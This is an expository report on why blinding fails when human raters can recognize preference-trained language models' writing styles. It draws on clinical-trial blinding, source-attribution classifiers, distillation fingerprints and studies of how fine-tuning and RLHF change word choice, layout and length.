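# Failure of blinding when raters recognize the outputs of preference-trained language models

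## What blinding is meant to prevent in comparisons of language models

Blinding, in a comparison of language models, means keeping the people who judge the answers from knowing which model wrote them. Developers use it to test whether training a model on human preferences has improved it. They show raters answers from the model before and after the training, without saying which version wrote which. But this training also changes how a model writes, so a rater who has seen enough of both versions can sometimes tell them apart within a few lines, and may then judge an answer partly by the model's reputation. Unblinding occurs when a rater knows or correctly suspects which model wrote an answer without being told.

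### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it from the web. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so when given a question it may produce something other than an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then produced what look like scraps of an almanac, including a notice about gambling law and a remark that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, replied to the same words with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

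Several training stages lie between those two replies. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue the next-word training on carefully chosen questions and answers, and the model learns to reply. In preference training, which comes next, people mark which of two or more answers to a prompt they prefer, and developers use these choices to push the model toward the preferred kind of answer. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer by how much people would probably like it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Many recent models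 also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Supervised fine-tuning corrects a model word by word, whereas preference training rewards or penalizes whole answers. According to Lambert, preference training largely teaches style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". These include warmth, length, hedging and the use of lists. Lambert also stresses that the full sequence of training after the base model changes much more than style. Evaluation is still difficult, because the training whose benefit a study is supposed to measure also leaves visible marks on the text.

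### The blinded pairwise comparison

Preference training earned much of its early reputation through comparisons by human raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that on instruction-following tasks, people preferred InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI models that set the pattern for RLHF, to much larger base models guided only by a prompt.

In the usual design, the pairwise comparison, two models receive the same prompt, and a rater sees their answers side by side without the models' names. The rater picks the better answer or, in some studies, declares a tie. The software randomizes which answer appears on the left, so that a habit of favouring that side helps neither model. The picks over many prompts give each model a win rate. To compare more than two models, researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength *s* such that model A beats model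 B with probability *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) follows this design closely. Five evaluators in each creative field judged every possible pairing of the outputs, six pairs per prompt, in random order and with the models anonymous, and explained each choice.

The same precautions appear in comparisons of a model with its own base. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) included 20 such pairs in a small human check of its results, hid the labels and balanced the order. However, an author of the paper did all the scoring, and would have been unusually well prepared to recognize the tuned model's prose after studying it.

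### The outcome assessor in a drug trial

Hiding model names from raters serves the same purpose as blinding in a medical trial. In a trial of an antidepressant, patients randomly receive either the drug or a placebo. An outcome assessor, who ideally had no part in the treatment, then interviews each patient and scores the symptoms. Suppose the assessor knows who took the drug and believes that it works. When a patient pauses before answering, the assessor has to decide whether the pause means sadness or only tiredness. The assessor's belief can influence that decision without any dishonesty, and if it influences enough decisions in the drug's favor, the drug will seem to work better than it does.

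*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials, describes blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from anyone it might influence. Blinding matters a great deal for outcomes that someone has to judge, such as pain, and probably very little for death from any cause. Choosing the better of two written answers also depends on judgment, so blinding matters nearly as much there as it does for pain.

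The size of the resulting bias is less certain than the reasoning for expecting it. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 meta-analysis of earlier studies, concluded with low certainty that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate benefits. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trial gives cleaner evidence because only the blinding differs. Three studies of that kind also found overestimation, with moderate certainty, and a fourth, on subjective scores, estimated it at about 0.2 standard deviations. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also cites investigations that found no such bias. The evidence suggests that unblinded assessors often inflate results somewhat, but there is no general figure for how much.

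Raters of language models may admire one company, assume that a newer version must be better, or be tired of chatbots, and blinding is meant to keep these attitudes from affecting their ratings. Researchers who evaluate language models have been slower to use blinding, or at least to report it, than those who test psychological treatments. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) found that, of 142 studies, 41 described their evaluators as blinded, 20 used unblinded evaluators, and 80 gave no information. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 trials in high-impact journals reported blinded assessors. That proportion is probably higher than it would be in less prominent journals, and 39% of the reports still said too little about how the blinding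 worked in practice.

### Hiding a name and hiding an identity

Trial teams match a placebo to the drug in colour, size and flavour because a distinctive taste can reveal the drug even when the label doesn't. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that slight but discernible differences can produce large bias. Side effects are harder to match than flavour. Ketamine often makes patients feel temporarily detached from themselves and their surroundings. In *Serial Ketamine Infusions as Adjunctive Therapy to Inpatient Care for Depression*, Jelovac, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) tried to disguise this by giving the comparison group midazolam, a sedative with noticeable effects of its own. At the end of treatment, raters who had not been told the assignments still correctly identified 90.6% of the ketamine patients and 96.7% of the midazolam patients. Psilocybin has the same problem.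 In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, the blinded rater on day 8 guessed correctly for 12 of the 17 patients on psilocybin and 15 of the 17 on niacin.

Both trials were formally blinded. However, as Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) explain in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, a trial can include a placebo group without its patients actually being blind.

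A language model's style can reveal its identity to raters, much as a side effect can reveal which treatment a patient received in a drug trial. This stylistic signature is the pattern of words, phrases, length, hedging and formatting typical of one model or one training stage. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rank unlabeled documents and removed the models' names from the filenames. They acknowledge in a footnote that the experts may still have known which model wrote a document. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The team left style and content alone to preserve the models' original output. That was reasonable, since an edited answer is no longer quite the model's own, but it meant that the blinding covered only the labels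 and filenames.

Designers of automated evaluations have also noticed that removing names may not be enough to hide a model's identity. *WorkFactory* (2026) uses a language model as the rater on a version of the same benchmark and instructs it not to infer a model's identity from style, filenames, metadata or self-description.

In this report, a text is *recognizable* if it contains enough information to identify its source, and it is *recognized* when a rater does identify the source. For example, a computer program might sort two models' answers almost perfectly by counting commas, while every human reader guesses at random. The answers would then be recognizable even though no human had recognized them.

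### From a telltale style to a biased result

A telltale style does not bias a comparison by itself. Four things have to hold together:

1. The text is recognizable.
2. The raters recognize it.
3. Recognition brings an expectation about quality.
4. The expectation moves the rating.

In an invented example, a prompt asks how long cooked beans keep in the refrigerator, and a base model and a preference-trained model give the same useful fact in different styles. The base model writes "3 or 4 days", adds that somebody's mother kept hers for a week, and continues with questions about rice and lentils, as if copying a forum page. The preference-trained model writes that cooked beans generally keep for three to four days, gives three bullet points on containers, smell and freezing, and ends by advising the reader to throw the beans out if in doubt.

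The rater has read hundreds of such pairs and sees at once which answer comes from the finished assistant. She assumes that the finished assistant is more reliable, so the mother's week-old beans now look to her like a sign of a careless source, and she picks the bulleted answer. Without that assumption, she would have smiled at the beans and called the pair a tie. The change from a tie to a win is an expectation effect, meaning that it comes from what the rater believes about the source and not from the text. If she had picked the bulleted answer because she found it easier to use, her vote would have been an ordinary preference, which blinding was never supposed to remove. The two motives can be very hard to separate in a real vote.

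Any of these steps can fail. If the prompt had asked for the chemical symbol for gold, for example, both models might have written "Au", and no reader or program could have told them apart.

A rater who is new to the work could also fail to recognize the answers about beans, however recognizable they are, and take the rambling one for a human's. Partial recognition is common in medicine. In *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome*, van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) found that assessors in a stroke trial guessed the treatment correctly for 58.2% of patients, against 50% by chance. Those who felt very sure were right 24 times out of 28, while those who felt unsure did no better than chance. Most assessors said they had guessed from how much the patient had improved, so some of the guesses probably followed from the outcome rather than influencing it. A rater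 of language models can reason the same way, deciding first that an answer is good and then that the better model must have written it.

A rater may also recognize the assistant's answer but have no opinion about assistants, or dislike their manner, which would bias the rater against preference training. Szigeti and colleagues isolated the effect of expectation by simulating trials of a drug that did nothing. Each trial had 230 patients, who guessed their treatment correctly 70% of the time. When patients' expectations had no effect on their scores, 5% of the trials showed a significant benefit, which is what chance alone produces. When patients expected more from the drug than from the placebo, and this expectation raised their scores, 78% of the trials showed a significant benefit.

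Finally, a rater's expectation may not change the rating. A rater checking answers against a food-safety table would mark wrong any claim that beans keep for three weeks, whoever wrote it. The ketamine trial is a partial parallel. Its raters identified nearly everyone's treatment, yet it found no significant advantage for ketamine. The difference was about 3 points on a 60-point scale, with a confidence interval from 8.5 points in ketamine's favour to 2.2 against. Widespread recognition therefore does not guarantee a positive result. But the interval is wide enough that a modest bias is still possible, and nobody measured what the raters expected.

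Suppose that raters correctly guess which model wrote which answer in a share *p* of pairs, that a share *q* of raters expects the preference-trained model to be better, and that this expectation shifts their votes by *d* percentage points toward the answer they believe is that model's. Correct guesses then help the preference-trained model and wrong guesses help the base model, so the preference-trained model's win rate rises by (2*p* − 1) × *q* × *d* points. With 70% correct guesses, half the raters holding the expectation, and a shift of 20 points, the gain is 4 points. That could change which of two nearly equal models wins, but would hardly matter if one model won 80% of comparisons. The bias disappears if guesses are right only half the time, or if *q* or *d* is zero. The formula assumes that raters who guess wrongly hold the expectation as often and as strongly as those who guess correctly,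 which may not be true of real raters.

Evaluators of language models seldom measure these quantities, although clinical researchers have indices for such guessing. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated a model partly by the description they had read of it. They recommend that every evaluation that depends on user judgment either hide the model's identity or measure what users expect. They leave open how well hiding the identity works, because an anonymous protocol removes it "only when users cannot recover it from the output".

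## Classifiers that identify the source model from its text

Researchers can find out whether a model's answers are recognizable without using human raters. They train a classifier to identify the source of a text, then test it on answers it has never seen. If it names the right model much more often than chance, the answers are recognizable.

### Building a source classifier

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment against which several later studies compare their results. It had four steps:

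1. They gave every model the same prompts, taken from a large collection of instructions and dialogues, and kept 11,000 answers per model.
2. They set aside 1,000 of each model's answers for testing and used the other 10,000 for training.
3. They took a text encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and added a final layer with one output for each candidate model. During training, the encoder received the first 512 tokens of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) together with the name of the model that wrote it. The training adjusted the network until the output for the right model tended to be the highest.
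4. They ran the classifier on the held-out answers and counted how often its highest output matched the true source.

Every model has to answer the same prompts. If one model had answered only cooking questions and another only history questions, a classifier could score well by recognizing the topic. With shared prompts, a classifier that found no difference between five models would be right 20% of the time.

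Much simpler programs can also do the job. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech, and gave the counts to a classifier made of many small decision trees. On a set of texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude, it reached F1 scores of 0.94 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Claude. (F1 combines how many of a model's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model, and a perfect score is 1.)

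### Five chat models, one token, four sizes

Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3) had written 97.1% of the held-out answers. When choosing between only two of the models, it was right 97.2% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the pair. Four smaller open models of similar size, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, were about as easy to tell apart, with 96.3% accuracy against a chance level of 25%.

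Even with only the first token of each answer, the classifier was right about half the time. Models tend to begin their answers differently, and ChatGPT often began with "Certainly". Accuracy rose as the classifier saw more of the answer and levelled off after about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, which share much of their training, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% by chance. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions were the hardest pair, at 63.1% against 50% by chance. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, classified about 3 million texts from 12 older models and also found that most misclassifications were between related models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

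The team also checked whether the classifier would find a difference between any two batches of text. They used one Llama model and changed only the sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses each token. The classifier was little better than chance at telling two settings apart, with accuracy between 50.0% and 59.6%. Across five different temperatures (the main randomness setting), accuracy was 37.9%, against 20% by chance. The settings therefore have a detectable effect on the text, but it is very small compared with the difference between models from different companies.

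The classifier also worked across different sets of prompts. Sun and colleagues trained it on the four open models' answers to one set and tested it on their answers to another. They used four sets, two of which came from real conversations between users and chatbots. Accuracy was between 88.3% and 99.1% for every combination of training and test sets.

### Where the signature lies

To find out what the classifier was using, the team altered the texts in controlled ways and trained a new classifier each time. Removing punctuation and formatting from the five chat models' answers lowered accuracy only from 97.1% to 95.1%. They then shuffled the remaining words of each answer, which removed the grammar and the argument but preserved which words were used and how often. The classifier was still right 88.9% of the time. Shuffling the letters as well lowered accuracy to 39.1%.

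Word choice is therefore enough to identify the source of most answers. The few points lost in the shuffling may understate how much information word order carries, because clues in a text overlap and a classifier that has lost one can often use another.

An even simpler method gave nearly the same result. The team scored each word and each pair of neighbouring words by how often it appeared in an answer and how rare it was across all the answers. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of these scores, then identified the right model 85.5% of the time. The weights show which phrases point to which model. For ChatGPT they included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and for Claude "here", "according to" and "based on". Claude often began by referring back to the user's material, as in "According to the text". Among the smaller models, Gemma tended to use "let me" and "know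 if".

A regular user could learn to notice phrases like these. Probably no reader would notice some other differences, such as Claude using "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models.

Classifiers can also identify a model from its layout alone. Sun and colleagues replaced all the ordinary text with "xxx", keeping only the headings, bold type, lists and similar marks, and the classifier was still right 73.1% of the time. ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each numbered item, while Claude used plain lists. But when the team asked the four open models to answer in plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

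### Newer models

All five chat models in that experiment have since been superseded, and several groups repeated the test or made it harder in the autumn of 2026. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, retrained the same method on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and models from Mistral and Meta. They required 90 to 220 words of continuous prose, without headings, lists or introductory remarks, so the classifier could not rely on bold type or an opening "Certainly!" The classifier named the right family 99.56% of the time, so newer models are evidently no harder to tell apart than the old ones.

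The signature changes from one version to the next. When Ko and colleagues tested the same classifier on later releases from the same five families, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy fell to 71.98%. It fell only to 95.04% on patents and question-and-answer posts, which were absent from the training data. The team's own method, ATLAS, was more accurate on new releases, at 84.30%. It adapts a language model separately to each family's writing and picks the family whose adapted model gives the text the highest probability, while limiting how much any single token can count. A rater who knows last year's Claude well would probably recognize some of this year's answers and miss others.

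The task matters as well. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, compared models from eight families, with a chance level of 12.5%. They trained simple classifiers on only about 640 answers per model and reached 81.4%. After they had removed the first and last words, the formatting, the capitals and the punctuation, the best standard classifier still managed 67.8%. The picture changed when they tested on a new set of prompts and sorted the results by task:

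| Task in the new prompts | Accuracy (chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining given sources | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a given text | 35.9% |

A model has less room to show its own habits when the prompt supplies most of the content. An evaluation made up of rewriting tasks should therefore be easier to blind than one made up of requests for advice, although each row is based on only 40 prompts.

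Modarres and colleagues also found that source models are easier to identify when other models' answers to the same prompt are available. They represented each answer as a list of numbers and subtracted the average for all eight models' answers to that prompt, which removed most of what the answers had in common. Accuracy with these representations rose from 66.0% to 83.8%. A rater in a pairwise comparison has a weaker form of this advantage, because differences in style stand out more when two answers to the same prompt are side by side.

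### Mistaking the set-up for the model

A classifier can also learn artifacts of data collection. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses 5,028 stored answers to questions about gifts, companies and products from five commercial systems, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity. The collection software limited the length of answers. In the largest part of the data, it cut off 83.1% of Gemini's answers mid-sentence, so a classifier could have identified Gemini by its incomplete endings.

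Żatuchin shortened every answer to its first 800 characters and kept all answers to the same prompt together in either the training or the test data. A classifier still identified the system from a single answer 97.84% of the time, compared with 31.5% for always guessing the most common system. A classifier given 24 statistics, mostly on layout and punctuation, and no information about which words the answer used reached 95.79%.

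Żatuchin also tested the classifier on a held-out group of answers that a different script had collected, with web search switched on and many of the prompts asking for sources. The classifier identified all 120 of Perplexity's answers but none of Grok's 120. The held-out answers may have come from a different version of Grok, so the change of script may not fully explain the failure. Still, a high score applies to a model together with the software around it. Human evaluations have the same weakness, since a rater can recognize a model because its answers always break off early, even when the surrounding software is what cuts them off.

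### Naming the source without training

Identifying which model wrote a text may no longer require training a classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a single text and asked which model had written it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples for comparison. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies.

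| Model asked | Right company, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right company, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The high figures in the first column of results show the share of texts from the three big companies that a model traced to the right company. They don't measure how often an answer of "Claude" was correct, and the models also gave that answer for many texts Claude had not written.

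The last column matters more for studies of preference training, because developers usually compare two versions of their own model, and identifying the company doesn't tell those versions apart. Even Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It tended to name an older model from the same company. The task was harder than a rater's, however, because a rater who knows there are only two candidates doesn't have to come up with a name.

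Desai and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers, and the three strongest gave similar reasons. They described GPT as hedging its claims, pointing out gaps in the evidence and leaving out the comma before "and" in a list. They associated Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around its dashes, and Gemini with stock clichés, piled-up adjectives and invented quotations. These explanations may not be what produced the answers, but they do show that the differences include habits a person could describe to a colleague and learn to look for.

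### One model in another's style

The style that identifies a model can come largely from its fine-tuning data, as it did in two experiments by Sun and colleagues. In the first, they fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. In the second, they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another copy on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

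Developers often train one model on the output of another, which is called distillation. Ko and colleagues applied ATLAS to six distilled models whose teachers were publicly known. For each model, it traced between 63.3% and 93.6% of the texts to the true teacher's family. In three other teacher–student pairs, Modarres and colleagues could still tell the student from the teacher 74.6%, 77.9% and 99.6% of the time, against 50% by chance.

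This may explain some of the mistakes that Desai and colleagues recorded. The three strongest models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and by GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% and 77% of the texts by the two releases before K3. Anthropic has accused both companies of training on Claude's output, and the change of style is consistent with that accusation but doesn't prove it. The models doing the attribution also tend to name a famous company when they don't recognize a text. That tendency cannot fully explain the results for K3 and GLM-5.3, because their texts shared particular habits with Claude's, such as its dry wit, that were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM texts.

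Raters could make the same mistake. A rater who admires Claude and mistakes Kimi's answer for Claude's may rate it higher as a result, so even a wrong guess about the source can bias the rating.

A model can pick up another model's style in the middle of a conversation. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the first four replies of a dialogue and a different model continue it. A classifier then tested whether the new reply was Sonnet's, with a threshold set to wrongly flag about 5% of Sonnet's own replies. It flagged DeepSeek's replies 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written the whole dialogue, but only 72% of the time when DeepSeek had taken over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, the figure fell from 87% to 54%. The drop was much smaller when GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first replies.

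Imitation of style seems to cause the effect. Much of it disappeared when another model restated the earlier replies in its own words, and when a third model rewrote them in its own style, the new reply shifted toward that model's style. Two models' answers may therefore be harder to tell apart when both continue the same stored conversation than when both answer a fresh question. Tian tested this only with classifiers, so the effect on human raters is unknown.

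### A classifier is not a rater

If a classifier does well on held-out answers, and the researchers have ruled out artifacts of how the answers were collected, then the answers are recognizable. A classifier that fails may just be weak, so its accuracy is only a lower bound on how recognizable the answers are. On the same five chat models, for example, four older encoders reached only 90.5% to 92.1% accuracy, while a newer one reached 97.1%.

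The classifier's success doesn't show that raters recognize models' outputs. In the main experiment, the classifier learned from 10,000 labelled answers per model, and its only task was to name the source. Raters usually get no labelled examples and no feedback on their guesses, and their task is to decide which answer is better. The classifier was much less accurate with only 10 training answers, identifying the four open models 40.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. However, many raters have used chatbots for years and may already know some models' styles.

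The difference can be large enough to change a result. In the earlier calculation, raters who guessed the sources correctly in 70% of pairs added 4 points to the preference-trained model's win rate. Sun and colleagues distinguished a Qwen base model from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time. Raters who matched that accuracy would add about 9.4 points if nothing else in the calculation changed, while raters who guessed at random on the same answers would add none.

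## How preference training changes the style of a model's text

The classifiers mostly separated models from different companies, but a developer testing whether preference training helped compares two versions of one model. Whether raters can tell those versions apart depends on how much the training changed the writing. Researchers can measure the change by comparing answers from several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved between training stages.

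### A base model against its assistant

The widest gap in style is between a base model and the finished assistant. Sun and colleagues distinguished a Qwen base model from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy, but this figure may overstate the difference in style because the two versions probably received different prompts. In the team's general set-up, base models continued passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, while instruction-tuned models answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. The base models also chose each token partly at random, with a penalty on repetition, while the tuned models always chose the most probable one. Sun and colleagues describe no separate set-up for the 96.8% test.

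If the two Qwen versions did receive these different prompts, the classifier could have succeeded partly by distinguishing web pages from chat topics. A rater who sees two answers to the same prompt has no such clue. The 9.4-point bias calculated earlier from this accuracy may therefore be an overestimate.

It is hard to compare base and tuned versions of a model using the same prompt, because a base model continues a text while an assistant responds to it. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared their output with the real second part. The base models continued the texts. The tuned models tended to answer questions in the passage, summarize it or grade it, until the team added an instruction to continue in the same style.

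In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed each base model three sample questions with answers before asking the real one. Their automatic filter still discarded between 9% and 24% of the base models' answers as off-topic, unfinished or full of junk, compared with mostly under 4% for tuned models. They treated the base models only as a reference point.

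The effect of the later training is clearer in layout. Using only headings, bold type, lists and similar marks, Sun and colleagues identified which of four instruction-tuned models had written an answer 77.7% of the time. For the base versions of the same models, accuracy was 38.5%, where chance is 25%. Base models mostly write plain text, so their layout does little to distinguish them. Part of this difference may again come from the prompts, since a passage from a web page is less likely to call for a bulleted list than a request for advice.

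Word choice followed the same pattern. With the words of each answer shuffled, the classifier identified the tuned models 88.9% of the time and the base models 68.3%. The base models tended to begin with the same few words, such as "the" and "and", while the tuned models' openings varied from company to company. The classifier had the most trouble separating the base versions of Llama and Qwen, with 81.7% accuracy, but it separated their tuned versions with 97.8% accuracy. Much of the style that distinguishes one company's assistant from another's therefore seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

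### Which stage changes the style most

An "instruction-tuned" model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and sometimes other stages, so researchers cannot tell from a comparison with the base model which stage caused a change in style. They need the checkpoints from between the stages, which the Allen Institute for AI has published for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

Qiu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At each stage, both models answered each of 263 open-ended questions at least 30 times. The team measured how much the answers differed on 25 features, including meaning, vocabulary, headings, length and stock phrases.

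Many of the differences in form between the two models became pronounced at SFT. Afterwards their answers grew closer in meaning, as the distance between them, measured with a text encoder, fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after the last stage. Over the same stages, the models came to differ more in their use of headings, opening remarks such as "Sure!" and closing offers of further help, but less in how densely they used lists. The gap in vocabulary variety widened at DPO and then narrowed.

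These numbers measure the distance between two models at the same stage. Both models can change a great deal and stay equally far apart, so the numbers don't show how far each one moved from its own previous checkpoint. A rater comparing versions before and after DPO would have to notice that change.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared each checkpoint with its own starting point, but they measured the variety of the answers rather than style directly. For two versions of OLMo 3, they generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used a text encoder to measure how much the 16 differed in meaning. The two versions went through the same kinds of training on different data. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the Think version learned from the written-out reasoning of only two other models. The Instruct version started from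 the Think version's SFT checkpoint and learned from a broader mixture of sources, without the reasoning.

| OLMo 3 version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Share of the base model's variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Each change is a percentage of the base model's variety. SFT caused the largest loss in both versions, but DPO removed nearly six times as much variety in Instruct as in Think, which had little left to lose. A third group of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the variety on average. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where the loss happens depends at least as much on the data as on the method.

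A model that answers in nearly the same way every time should be easier for raters to recognize. However, the team's measure of variety in wording stayed level or rose during the same training, so the answers narrowed more in content than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model's wording became much more varied while its stories became more alike.

Together, the two studies indicate that most of the change in style happens during SFT. Neither supports a general estimate of how much preference training adds, because the amount depended on the data in one study and on the stylistic feature in the other.

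### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training can give a model habits that nobody intended. If raters even slightly favour answers containing a certain word, training repeatedly rewards the model for using it. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) investigated whether such a preference explained why certain words spread through scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They identified 21 words, including "delves", "underscores" and "intricate", that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no evident reason and that ChatGPT used more than human scientists did.

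In an online experiment, 201 people in India chose between two abstracts of the same paper. ChatGPT had written both, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Overall, participants slightly favored the abstracts without the words, though the difference could easily be chance. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence of an abstract, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they favored the abstracts with the words by a negligible amount.

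Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. If so, the experiment detected an expectation effect, in which participants recognized the word as a sign of AI and rated the text lower because of it. It would also mean that raters can like a word at first and avoid it once it becomes known as a sign of AI.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) is a follow-up that avoided the best-known words. It gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and compared the words in their continuations. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, and the base model used it 0.6 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. A few words, such as "radar", appeared more often only because the tuned model picked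 them up from the abstracts' topics. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

They then generated thousands of short abstracts, removed those containing any of the 21 notorious words, and scored the rest by how many of the newly found words they contained. They chose 30 pairs that matched in topic and length but had very different scores. The 400 participants came from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters there. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants for inattention or haste, and the rest chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

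That result is significant in a simple test on the 4,039 choices, but the test treats every choice as independent even though the same people judged many pairs. The paper also reports a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its standard error works out to about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 49% to 55.5% for the true figure, so participants may have had no preference. In pairs where the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time, possibly because they reacted to that word as the earlier group had reacted to "delve".

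RLHF could turn a preference as slight as 52.4% into a strong habit. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, fitted so that the probability of raters preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a difference of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the score minus β times the model's divergence from its starting point, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the model's starting probability of giving each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results, so the ratio of A's probability to B's is multiplied by exp(0.096/β). That factor is 2.6 when β is 0.1 and about 120 when β is 0.02.

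Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, and reward models estimate preferences with error. But the calculation shows how a preference for a word, too slight for raters to notice in themselves, can lead a model to use that word in almost every answer.

It is uncertain how much of the overuse comes from preference training. Juzek and Ward compared a base model with a fully tuned one and attribute the difference mainly to preference training, arguing that nobody has shown SFT to cause overuse. But the fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed that SFT alone can pass one model's recognizable style on to another. If the SFT data came from a model that overused "underscore", the tuned model could have learned the overuse from them. Only the intermediate checkpoints could settle this, and Meta does not publish them for Llama.

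### Longer answers, and easier to detect

Length may be the easiest change for a rater to see. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, a study of machine-written text, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) compared three versions of the original Llama 7B: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in classic RLHF. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered in six words that sandy soil does. The SFT model wrote two sentences, adding the soil's acidity and the need for compost. The PPO model wrote nearly the same two sentences and added two more on watering and sunlight, which the question had not asked about. Across the whole set, average sentence length roughly tripled after SFT and rose again after PPO.

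The share of distinct word sequences in the answers fell at the same time, from 0.42 for the base model to 0.24 after SFT and 0.18 after PPO. Xu and Zubiaga describe the later text as more repetitive. Length probably explains some of the fall, because a longer text has more chances to repeat a phrase. The OLMo 3 study used a measure of wording that corrects for length, and that measure stayed level or rose.

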